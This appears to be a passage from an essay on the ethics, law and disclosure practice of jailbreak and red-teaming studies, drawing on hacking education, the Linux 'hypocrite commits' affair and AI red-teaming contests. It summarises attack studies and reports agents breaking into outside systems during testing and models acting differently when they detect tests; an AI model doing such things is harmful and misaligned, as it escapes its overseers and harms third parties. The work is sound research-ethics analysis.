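*Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman, 2022) reports on a Dutch project that did cover conduct. The researchers surveyed young people on computing courses three times, choosing this group because they expected it to be at higher risk of offending. In each survey, between 45 and 51 per cent admitted to at least one offence that requires a computer or network, such as hacking or vandalising data. Students with more computing knowledge were more likely to have offended.

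These figures are less alarming than they look, because the most common offence was guessing somebody's password, which about a quarter had done and which requires no training. Knowledge may lead to offending, some people may gain knowledge by offending, or an interest in computers may lead to both. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues also found that students who offended were more likely to use their skills to help others. NSCR's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour*, a summary from the Dutch institute that helped run the study, gives examples such as fixing other people's computer problems and reporting security flaws. A participant's enthusiasm for attacking systems is therefore poor evidence of what they will do with the skill.

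### When a university taught virus writing

Universities had a similar debate in 2003, when the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write computer viruses. John Aycock, the professor in charge, argued that professionals who want to stop viruses should be able to write one.

The anti-virus industry condemned the virus-writing course. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003), an article in a trade publication, called it "an extreme case of barking up the very wrong tree". Two professional groups argued in a joint statement, included in eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, that students could instead dissect the many viruses already in circulation. A consultant at the security company Sophos called the course an "appalling idea" in Times Higher Education, and the company's chief executive said, according to IT World Canada, that people who had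 written viruses need not apply for jobs there.

The university went ahead but took elaborate precautions, which Aycock and Barker (2004) describe in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter the laboratory. They signed a legal agreement, and anyone who preferred not to could move to another computing course without penalty.

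The laboratory had no outside network connection, and cameras recorded who was there. Students could not take phones, laptops or disks past a line of coloured tape on the floor. They worked in pairs, and both partners had to log in to start a session, so misusing a machine would have required two people to cooperate. Every virus had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the laboratory or after December 2003. At the end of the course, staff wiped the disks.

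These precautions worked well against accidents and theft, but they could not stop students from taking knowledge home. The university relied on the legal and ethical teaching to address that risk, and Aycock and Barker acknowledge that they had not measured how well the non-technical precautions worked.

More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against Calgary's malware course, but five years later Ford and Allen knew of no immediate damage from the classes or the students (*Malware teaching considered harmful?*, 2008). Some companies had become more receptive by 2005, when Calgary added spam and spyware to its teaching. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of one security firm, who said he would rather hire people who had already studied how spam works.

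Bruce Schneier, a security expert, drew a similar lesson from a course on malicious software at Sonoma State University in California. In *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, Schneier (2007) notes that no new malware escaped and no "new breed of supervillian" graduated. He also notes that no student wrote a virus for a class project. The course is therefore a weak test of whether writing one corrupts people.

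The lack of known offenders is weaker evidence than it seems. IT World Canada reported that Calgary expected 16 students. Suppose 16 enrolled and each had a 1 per cent chance of later committing a serious offence. The chance that none would offend is 0.99^16, or about 85 per cent. Even if somebody had watched all 16 for years and seen no offence, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 17 per cent. Apparently nobody did watch them, so an offence could also have gone undetected.

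More recent research hasn't filled the gap. Hynninen notes in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education* that warnings about hacking courses creating criminals seem to be mostly anecdotal. He analysed 110 students' reflections on his own course at a Finnish university of applied sciences, where they had practised attacks such as password cracking. More of them wrote about defence (82) than about offensive skills (54), and only four described learning a practical hacking skill without making clear whether they would use it ethically. But the students were writing for their teacher and for credit, so few who planned to misuse their skills would have said so.

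A jailbreak study should add less to its participants' ability to do harm than Calgary's course added to its students', because a semester of hacking lessons teaches much more than an hour with a chatbot. But the students needed programming skills, and many presumably wanted careers that a conviction would end. A jailbreak study can recruit almost anyone who can type, and its participants may have no professional reputation to protect.

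### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show which of these uncertainties matters most. The expected harm from training is the number of participants, times the added chance that each will misuse what they learned, times the harm a misuser does. Researchers can estimate the added chance by taking the five premises in order and multiplying their percentages, each measured as a share of the people left after the previous premise.

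Every number in this table is invented, as are the sums of money that follow it. The hypothetical study has 100 participants.

| Invented input | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain skill | 60% | 90% |
| Keep it | 50% | 90% |
| Can use it on current systems | 50% | 90% |
| Could not easily have learned it elsewhere | 20% | 80% |
| Misuse it | 1% | 5% |
| **Added chance of misuse per participant** | 0.03% | 2.9% |
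| **Expected number of misusers** | 0.03 | 2.9 |

If each misuser does $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is $600 on the optimistic assumptions and about $58,000 on the pessimistic ones. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer repairs a safeguard because of the study, and that the repair stops five other people who would each have done the same amount of harm. The expected benefit is then 0.3 × 5 × $20,000, or $30,000. That is 50 times the expected harm in the optimistic case but only about half of it in the pessimistic case.

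None of the pessimistic premises is absurd, and small disagreements about each one multiply into an almost hundredfold difference. A research team that calls the risk "negligible" should therefore explain which premise it thinks is false.

The ratio of benefit to harm stays the same however severe the harm is, provided it is equally severe on both sides of the comparison. If each misuser did $20 million worth of harm instead of $20,000, the repair would also prevent harm on that larger scale. But precautions would become far more valuable. In the optimistic case, halving the risk would save $300,000 instead of $300.

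Expected harm grows with the number of participants. Even on the optimistic assumptions, a contest with 10,000 entrants would be expected to produce three misusers and $60,000 worth of harm. The benefit would grow more slowly, because later entrants would mostly find faults that others had already found. An organiser should therefore stop recruiting when new participants no longer find new faults.

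The benefit also depends on whether the developer makes a repair. The study breaks even with a 0.6 per cent chance of repair under the optimistic assumptions, but needs a chance of about 58 per cent under the pessimistic ones. If the developer has said that it won't act on the results, the team has to justify the training risk by the scientific knowledge alone. The calculation also leaves out fairness, since the people a repair protects may not be the people a participant harms.

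### Teaching participants less

Harmless stand-in tasks are probably the most useful precaution. Hong and colleagues used a stand-in virus. Ford and Allen taught their security students with harmless programs that illustrated how malicious ones work, and report good exam results and no known incidents. A jailbreak study can do the same by having participants try to extract an invented secret from a chatbot.

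Participants can still learn from attacking a harmless target, because someone who gets a chatbot to reveal a made-up password has practised getting past a refusal. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before they draw conclusions about dangerous ones. But the more closely a stand-in resembles the real task, the better it predicts performance and the better it may serve as practice. A very artificial task teaches fewer skills that are useful in real attacks, but its results may also apply less well to them. Inie and colleagues wonder whether this happened in HackAPrompt, a large contest in which entrants almost always had to make the model print the same phrase, because that goal may have influenced their strategies.

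A team can partly avoid this conflict by building a test system with safeguards unlike those of any commercial chatbot. This works for studying how people behave, such as how long they persist after a refusal, but not for finding faults in a particular product.

Researchers studying untrained people lose little by withholding coaching, since templates and examples would make participants less typical. A team that mainly wants to find faults has a better reason to coach, but it could hire professionals instead. Kim and colleagues observed that most of the improvement came after the first success, which also suggests ending a session at that point. Researchers would then lose data on how attacks develop, so they should do this only if they don't need that data.

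Sanders calls **screening** essential for identifying ethical hackers, but it would be hard to do well in a jailbreak study. In another invented example, which is generous to the test, 10 of 1,000 applicants would misuse what they learned, and the test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. The researchers would turn away 107 people, 99 of them harmless, and still admit two future misusers. Losing a place in a one-hour study is a small injustice, so screening might be worthwhile before a study of very dangerous material. In a study of fake news, it would mostly distort the sample and give the researchers false confidence.

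If participants attack retired models, the prompts they find are less likely to work on models still in use, although their general skill may carry over. The study also loses most of the benefit that would come from repairs, because nobody will fix a retired model. Retired models therefore suit research on participants' behaviour better than research on current safeguards.

**Debriefing** may affect how people use a skill, though it can't remove it. Hynninen added short questions about legal and illicit uses to the exercises in the last year of his course and thinks they may have led students to consider ethics more often. Researchers running a jailbreak study could ask similar questions during the session as well as at the end. In the Buffalo survey, students were less interested in hacking, even legal hacking, when they thought they would probably get caught. A warning that developers keep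 logs and close accounts might therefore deter more people than a lecture on values, though neither has been shown to prevent misuse after a jailbreak study.

Researchers could also measure how much their studies teach. A team could recruit 200 people, randomly choose half to take part now, and ask the other half to wait. Three months later, it would give everyone the same harmless task on a current model, after which the waiting group could take part. The difference between the groups' results on the task would show how much skill had lasted and transferred. That would replace the guesses behind the first three premises with evidence, though it wouldn't show who would do harm.

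## Permission to attack: lessons from offensive security research

Offensive security researchers attack computer systems to learn how to defend them. They use much the same methods as criminals, so the legitimacy of an attack depends on authorisation, meaning that the system's owner agreed to it beforehand. A review board may never ask about authorisation, because its approval criteria concern the people in a study and not the owner of the system they attack.

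### Consent, scope and rules of engagement

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its own systems and report how they did it. The owner consents in a written agreement, whose scope lists which systems the testers may attack and when. The agreement also sets rules of engagement, such as which methods to avoid, how to handle confidential data and whom to phone if something breaks. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), these rules give testers the authority to carry out defined activities without asking again each time. Testers have no permission to access a server outside the scope, even if they mean well.

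Permission must also come from someone with the authority to give it. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired two penetration testers to assess the security of several buildings, including a county courthouse. When they broke into the courthouse at night, the county sheriff arrested them, arguing that the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. They spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

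Chatbots can raise the same problem. A shop's customer-service bot may run on a model that another company developed. The shop can agree to an attack on its bot, but the developer's terms still apply to the model underneath.

Security researchers often don't need permission to take apart a product they own, because nobody else depends on that copy. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A team that uses one needs no company account and takes up no company's staff time, though it must still follow the model's licence and the criminal law. But a downloaded model lacks the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial chatbot, so researchers can't use it to test those safeguards.

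### The "hypocrite commits" affair

Kohno and colleagues discuss the best-known recent case of security research without permission, a study of deliberately flawed code. The study targeted Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Anyone can propose a change to its core, the kernel, by emailing a piece of code called a patch. Developers called maintainers read the patches and decide which to accept.

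In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip a security flaw into Linux inside a patch that appeared to fix a minor bug. They sent maintainers some of these patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", under false names and without telling anyone at Linux about the study. By their own account, they revealed the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and supplied a correct one instead. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that a later review found none of the deliberately flawed code in the main version of the kernel.

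The maintainers lost time and were deceived. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later investigated. In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader pointed to a reviewer who had tried to mentor the supposed newcomer. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, didn't think the affair had done much technical damage but called it "obviously a breach of trust".

Wu and Lu hadn't asked an IRB to review the experiment beforehand, because they didn't think they were doing research on people. Other researchers complained in late 2020 to the conference that had accepted the paper. The university's IRB then reviewed the study and determined that it was not human research. In a clarification that December, Wu and Lu said they had studied problems in the patching process, not the behaviour of individuals, and had collected no personal information.

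That explanation depends on the strict reading of "about whom" in the Common Rule. The researchers communicated with the maintainers and used their replies, so the board could conclude that there were no human subjects only by treating the replies as information about something other than the maintainers. But patching consists largely of people reading code, and the study tested whether those people would notice a flaw. If the board had found human subjects, it would have had to ask whether the study met the conditions for waiving consent, as boards do for phishing experiments.

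The public row began in April 2021, partly through a misunderstanding. Another developer at the university had posted a faulty patch produced by an experimental tool, according to the Linux news site LWN, which destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Kernel developers suspected that the deliberate attacks were continuing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable releases of Linux, announced a ban on all contributions from the university and called for a review of its earlier ones.

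On 21 April, the computer science department's leaders wrote that they had "learned today" about the details of the research, according to a copy posted to the oss-sec mailing list in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study* (2021). Two days later, the Linux Foundation sent the university a list of demands, which Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* describes as conditions for seeking forgiveness. One demand was that future ethics reviews should normally ensure that people consent to experiments on them. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper.

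The advisory board reported on 5 May, after 85 kernel developers helped recheck the university's past contributions. It recommended that patches be reviewed internally before submission, and that Linux developers and researchers write a guide to good practice. On 9 May, the department apologised again for an "inappropriately designed" project, in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Linux's guidelines now require researchers to get developers' agreement before experimenting on them.

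Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer, noted in the LWN discussion that the university still denied having done research on human subjects. He suspected that admitting it would have caused trouble with the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work.

### Could the researchers have asked?

Some LWN readers thought the critics were overreacting. One compared the flawed patches to the fake phishing emails his employer sends to staff without their individual consent. Another replied that somebody senior would have approved those emails.

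That reply suggests a compromise the researchers could have tried. In many penetration tests, a few managers know about the attack, but the staff who must respond to it do not. Wu and Lu could have asked one or two senior Linux developers for permission and agreed with them on which patches to send and how to stop them, without telling the reviewers. The reviewers would still have been research subjects who hadn't consented, so the study would also have needed an IRB to waive consent. An owner's permission to test a system is separate from a person's consent to take part in research, and the Minnesota study had neither.

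If a team sends lay participants to attack a live commercial chatbot without the developer's permission, neither the participants' consent nor IRB approval can substitute for it. The attacks may also affect the company's employees. Software handles most refusals, but employees may read the conversations it flags, and 100 participants asking for weapons information could set off an investigation. The employees would then be spending their time on a threat that isn't real, somewhat as the Linux maintainers did.

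The comparison has limits. A chatbot company sells access to millions of people and expects some of them to misbehave, while a community of developers depends on good faith. Jailbreak attempts also leave the product unchanged for other users, whereas a flawed patch would have reached them. The burden on the company is therefore probably much smaller, unless the study is large.

Jailbreak studies may place a greater burden on participants than the Linux study did. Wu and Lu sent the patches themselves, whereas a jailbreak team has lay people carry out the unauthorised act, often under terms those people accepted in their own names. People at Minnesota who had no part in the study lost the right to contribute to Linux because they shared an email domain with the researchers. A company might similarly suspend a whole university's accounts.

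If researchers always needed permission, companies could decide who examines them, and the companies that Feffer and colleagues asked didn't reply. An unauthorised study can therefore be justified if its question is important, permission is unavailable and no open-weight model would be suitable. In that case, the researchers should make the attacks themselves where possible, because they can understand the risks, get legal advice and gain the most from the results. In a study of untrained people, the participants have to make the attacks, so permission is more important for them than for experts.

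### Terms of service and US computer-crime law

Participants are more likely to break their contract with the AI company than any other rule. OpenAI's terms in 2025 prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy that year prohibited jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. Participants who break these terms can lose their accounts, and a company could in principle sue them, so a gift card does not adequately compensate them for the risk.

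Criminal liability is less likely, but the law leaves some doubt. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even for an improper purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

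By that reasoning, someone with a valid account who types a forbidden request into a chatbot probably commits no federal computer crime, since the company lets account holders send prompts. This is less clear if the attack extracts another user's data, or if the participant opens a new account after a ban. Companies may still call clever prompting hacking. After the New York Times submitted evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI claimed in a 2024 court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. That was an argument in a copyright dispute, not a criminal charge, but it shows how a company might treat an unwelcome test.

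In May 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, someone must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use the results primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

A lay participant may not meet these conditions. The policy doesn't require professional qualifications, but a person who joins a study for $15 or for fun may not be acting "solely" to test for a flaw, and the research team, not the participant, decides how to use the results. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that writes a racist joke has a security flaw. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges and companies can still sue. A later administration could also change it.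 A written protocol that states the safety purpose and sets limits on the attacks can improve participants' position, but it can't guarantee that the policy will protect them.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 offers researchers less protection. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a planned legal defence, citing people briefed on it. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a weakness. They would need to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, roughly 0.4 per cent of the country's cybersecurity workforce. They would also have to run the tests themselves rather than direct others to do so.

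A jailbreak study with lay participants would fail almost all of those conditions, and its basic design is to direct others to attack. Jen Ellis, an adviser to the British government, objected that tying the defence to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government replied that it was still refining the proposal. The Record reports that the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany and the United States have less restrictive laws.

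### When getting the output is a crime

For most kinds of harmful output, the legal question is whether the participant was allowed to attack the system. Child sexual abuse imagery is different because the output itself is illegal. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating or possessing such images is already a crime in Britain, even if AI generated them. A participant who got an image generator to produce one could therefore break the law. US federal law also makes this material illegal and has no general exception for researchers.

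Neither an IRB nor the developer can waive that law. Writing as a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models would produce this material, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did, so they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. During the debate on changing the law, the government warned that testers could face prosecution for images created in a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

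Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the Secretary of State to create a defence for people whom the government authorises to test technology. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody on its own, because the defence depends on further regulations and on an authorisation from the Secretary of State. The regulations can attach conditions, charge fees and make it an offence to breach the conditions. The authorisation is a statutory version of a penetration tester's, except that the government gives permission because the technology's owner can't.

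The offences that the defence can cover are a useful guide to what a study should avoid. They involve images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made without consent. One of them is requesting the creation of such an intimate image of an adult. Courts would have to decide whether a prompt to a chatbot counts as a request. If it does, a participant could commit the offence even when the model refuses.

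Text can also be illegal, so a team can't remove the legal risk just by switching off a chatbot's image generator. The list includes possession of advice on sexually abusing children, and Hanson mentions testing whether models give advice on grooming.

The wording of section 111 doesn't restrict authorisation to professionals, but the government doesn't seem to have the general public in mind. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and child protection charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as examples of testers. It also promises a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. Recruiting lay people for this work would be hard to justify even with a legal defence, since trained analysts can do it and the material is among the most distressing there is.

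In studies that let participants choose the harm, as Anthropic's did, the instructions should explicitly rule out these topics, and software should block requests about them before they reach the model. The team should agree with the university's lawyers on what to do if illegal material appears anyway, because routine research habits, such as taking a screenshot of the material or emailing it to a colleague, could be offences.

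### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test a system in good faith within stated rules. Software companies have made such promises for years to people who report security flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits if researchers followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from having their accounts terminated for the same work.

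The second promise matters because a company that never sues researchers can still stop a study by closing their accounts. But a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside organisations, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or offer a fair appeal to people who lose their accounts.

Their most important condition is that a company must not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. They found that Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave the companies this discretion at the time, which meant they could withdraw protection if they disliked the findings. A penetration tester avoids this problem because the contract sets out what is permitted before anyone knows the results.

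The proposal is broader than Britain's planned defence because it depends on what people do, not on their credentials. Lay people could qualify in principle, but someone who has never reported a software flaw is unlikely to know the established practices, let alone follow them. The research team would have to handle the reporting, and the company would have to agree that its promise covers everyone who acts under the team's protocol. Longpre and colleagues wrote mainly about researchers, so a team should get the company's written agreement to protect the people it recruits, rather than assume that a company adopting the proposal has already agreed to this.

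*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) later proposed standard reports for AI flaws and programmes that accept a wide range of them. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing of their own systems as authorised. Developers now have a ready-made text to use, but participants are protected only if the developer of the chatbot they are testing has adopted a safe harbour.

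Developers have tended to grant narrower permissions. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of model prompts and responses, so an ordinary jailbreak didn't qualify. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks that exposed dangerous information, including about biology, but they chose who could take part. Such programmes favour applicants with relevant experience, which lay participants lack.

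None of these arrangements gives an ordinary person permission to attack whichever chatbot they like. The most reliable protection is a written agreement between the research team and the developer that names the study, the accounts, the dates and the permitted topics, and covers every participant. It works like the scope of a penetration test, and participants don't have to understand computer law for it to protect them.

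### Contests with the developer's permission

Contests are the main places where lay people already have permission to attack AI safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a test version of its Claude model that had new filters against questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages. Four participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

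Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs a website where people compete to break AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. Contestants attacked 22 AI models in 44 simulated situations. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts, about 3 per cent, made a model break its rules.

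These contests solve much of the authorisation problem. The organisers provide accounts, so entrants don't risk their own, and publish rules on what entrants may attack. They are already in contact with the developers and can pass on the findings. They can also build the environment so that a successful attack affects nobody outside it.

But permission only determines who may attack. Entrants in Anthropic's contest were still trying to get information about chemical weapons, so concerns about uplift and exposure remained. Gray Swan's contest rewarded success, which affects motivation in ways that would worry a review board. An organiser that works with developers also depends on their cooperation, and a developer may withhold a model or object to publication. Researchers should agree on publication rights before the contest starts, just as penetration testers agree beforehand on who will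 see their report.

Contests are also a poor source of data on ordinary users, because prizes and leaderboards attract enthusiasts who enter repeatedly. A university team could instead ask an organiser for access to the same test environment and recruit its own lay participants, paying each a flat fee. The study would then have a contest's permission to attack the system, along with the sampling and ethics review of a laboratory study.

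### Attacks on agents that can act

An AI agent is a system that can take actions with software tools, such as sending emails, buying goods or changing files. A chatbot that fails produces harmful text, which does nothing until a person uses it, but an agent that fails may harm somebody before the participant finishes reading its reply. It might, for example, email a real person or try to break into another organisation's computers.

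Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that advanced models have hacked organisations, including governments, while developers were testing them. In one case, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and according to Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, months passed before anyone detected and disclosed it. The British government has announced plans for containing such incidents and reporting serious ones, including near misses. Muncaster doesn't describe any lay participants in these cases, but the cases show that organisations with far more expertise than a typical university team have failed to keep agents inside a test.

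The developer's permission is not enough for a study of agents. A company that authorises attacks on its own model can't also authorise the model to enter a hospital's network, just as permission from Iowa's court administration did not bind the county sheriff. A participant who deliberately directed an agent at the hospital might be committing a computer crime. A participant whose agent got in by accident would have a better defence, but the hospital would suffer the same damage.

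The team should therefore give the agent simulated tools, such as a fake inbox and invented money, on a computer with no connection to the outside world, and have software record what it tries to do. This is how Gray Swan's contest let people attack agents without real victims. Someone on the team should watch the agent live and be able to shut it down, because reading the log the next day would be too late to stop an email.

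Imitation tools make a study less realistic, and some models may behave differently if they detect a test. These drawbacks are acceptable when lay participants carry out the attacks, because they can't be expected to predict what an agent will do with a real network connection. A developer that needs a test with live tools can use its own staff and get permission from every organisation the agent could reach.

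## Whether to publish the attacks

At the end of an attack study, the researchers have to decide what to make public. A study has several products, and the researchers can release some without releasing the others.

The research team has a finding, such as the share of untrained participants who got past a chatbot's refusals, and a general description of the kind of flaw they exploited. It also has the exact prompts participants typed, the harmful outputs the chatbot produced, and the full transcripts, which include failed attempts and anything participants wrote about themselves.

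These products create different risks. An attacker learns little from a success rate except that the safeguard can fail. An exact prompt may work for anyone who pastes it into the chatbot, even if they don't understand why it works. An output can do harm without the prompt; a fake news story, for example, is ready to post. A transcript can also embarrass the participant who wrote it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term information hazard for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A working jailbreak is an information hazard even before anyone misuses it. A fake news story isn't one by this definition, because its content is false, but it can still deceive people if a team releases it.

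### Full and coordinated disclosure

Software researchers have argued for decades about how to reveal a flaw. Under full disclosure, they publish all the details immediately, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. Supporters say that users can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about, that criminals may already have found it, and that a company has little reason to fix a flaw it can keep secret.

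But attackers read the details too, and they often act faster than defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had started using more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public. The researcher and the maker usually agree on a date for publishing it, and the announcement explains how users can remove the flaw or limit the damage. If no maker exists or nobody replies, the researcher can go to a computer emergency response team, an organisation that handles security reports, and share the details only with people the team trusts.

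A fixed deadline prevents the maker from delaying a fix forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days and then publishes the flaw even if no fix is ready. Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers who attack language models contact the developer 60 to 90 days before publication.

Both camps reject permanent secrecy and disagree mainly about when to publish and in how much detail. Secrets are hard to keep, and relying on them gives defenders a false sense of security. Secrecy also conflicts with the scientific practice of letting others check the work.

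### Why AI may be different

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile because a malicious person could easily do the same.

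Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that AI researchers have relied too heavily on the comparison with software. They propose judging each case by how much publication would help attackers and defenders. Publication helps either group to the extent that they couldn't have got the knowledge elsewhere and are able to use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place.

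Software flaws usually meet these extra conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Some flaws outside software have no such remedy. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably helps security less in AI than in software.

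They were writing about AI research in general and left out the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot is a mixed case. The developer runs every copy, so it can block a particular prompt for all users at once, but this rarely removes the weakness behind it. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw may be inherent in the model, or that removing it may require prohibitively expensive retraining. If the model is open-weight, people already have copies that the developer can't change.

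The exact prompt is therefore the most dangerous thing to publish in the short run, but also the easiest for a developer to block. The class of weakness takes more skill to exploit and may last for years. Waiting 90 days makes sense for the prompt but may achieve little for the class of weakness, because the developer may be no closer to a solution by then. The team then has to choose between describing an unfixed weakness and keeping quiet about it indefinitely. Publishing a general description is usually better, because other developers can't look for a weakness they haven't heard of, although this argument is weaker when the possible harm is more severe.

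According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A study of lay participants gives a rough idea of how many people are in that zone. If 70 of 80 novices get past a safeguard in ten minutes, their prompts contain little that another novice couldn't work out. If only two succeed, their prompts could be valuable to thousands of people who would otherwise have failed. Researchers should therefore be most careful about publishing prompts when their study shows that the safeguard usually works.

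### What four teams released

In August 2022, Ganguli and colleagues released the 38,961 attacks that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. Yu and colleagues released a dataset in 2024 alongside their fake news experiment. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used software to attack three commercial models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and the results were published in October 2026.

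| Study | Exact prompts | Harmful outputs | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Released | Released | Not needed for its own models |
| Fake news experiment and forum jailbreaks | Released | Released | Given, on an unstated date |
| Software attacks on three models | Withheld, but available on request | Unclear | None |
| MLCommons benchmark | Open only to authorised reviewers | Open only to authorised reviewers | Given under a standing policy |

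Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against releasing the attacks. In favor of release, they wrote that other researchers could use the attacks to study how safeguards fail and to build filters. Few groups could afford to collect such data, since payments to crowdworkers alone had come to at least $60,000. A widely used dataset of about 5,000 similar conversations also provided a precedent.

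However, somebody could train a deliberately harmful model on the published data. This fear was realistic because an independent developer had done so that June with posts from an abusive web forum. The attacks might also expose unknown flaws in systems already in use, upset people who read them, or reveal personal information. The researchers also listed bad publicity for Anthropic as a drawback.

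The researchers consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that used language models, most of whom favoured release. The researchers still regretted deciding "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. Publishing their reasons lets outsiders challenge them, which most papers don't allow. But a list of pros and cons doesn't show how the researchers weighed them. A company that expects bad publicity from a release also has a conflict of interest, since it may hide a useful dataset or release a dangerous one to look open.

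Yu and colleagues released their dataset openly and notified developers. They also worked with the developers on the problem and censored some harmful details in the paper's examples. But they don't say how long the developers had before the data appeared, so a reader can't tell whether this was coordinated disclosure or full disclosure with notice given only as a courtesy.

Owiredu-Ashley had an automated attacker hold 15 conversations with the models, and four ended in a jailbreak. The paper describes the general approaches that worked but withholds the prompts, on the grounds that their exact wording could help attackers more than it would help research. It also withholds two of the five harmful goals.

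Other parts of the release undercut this caution. Owiredu-Ashley's list of released materials includes the attacker, a language model trained to write attacks without refusing. Someone who has it can generate new prompts without the old ones. The experiment ran the attacker on four expensive data-centre processors, which would put off most casual users but not a well-funded criminal. Owiredu-Ashley also reports releasing the conversation logs but states that nobody distributed the generated content, so it is unclear whether the harmful replies are public.

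MLCommons has the most developed rules. Its benchmark reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11 to 19 per cent, and which broad categories of attack worked best, but it doesn't identify the twelve attacks used or include any of the prompts or code. Maple and colleagues reason that nobody can take back a published result, so they judged each release by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether attackers lack mainly information or mainly materials.

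These rules can restrict the publication of results as well as attacks. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, MLCommons expects to publish only results pooled across all the models, so that nobody can look up the weakest one. The team expected to be similarly cautious about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

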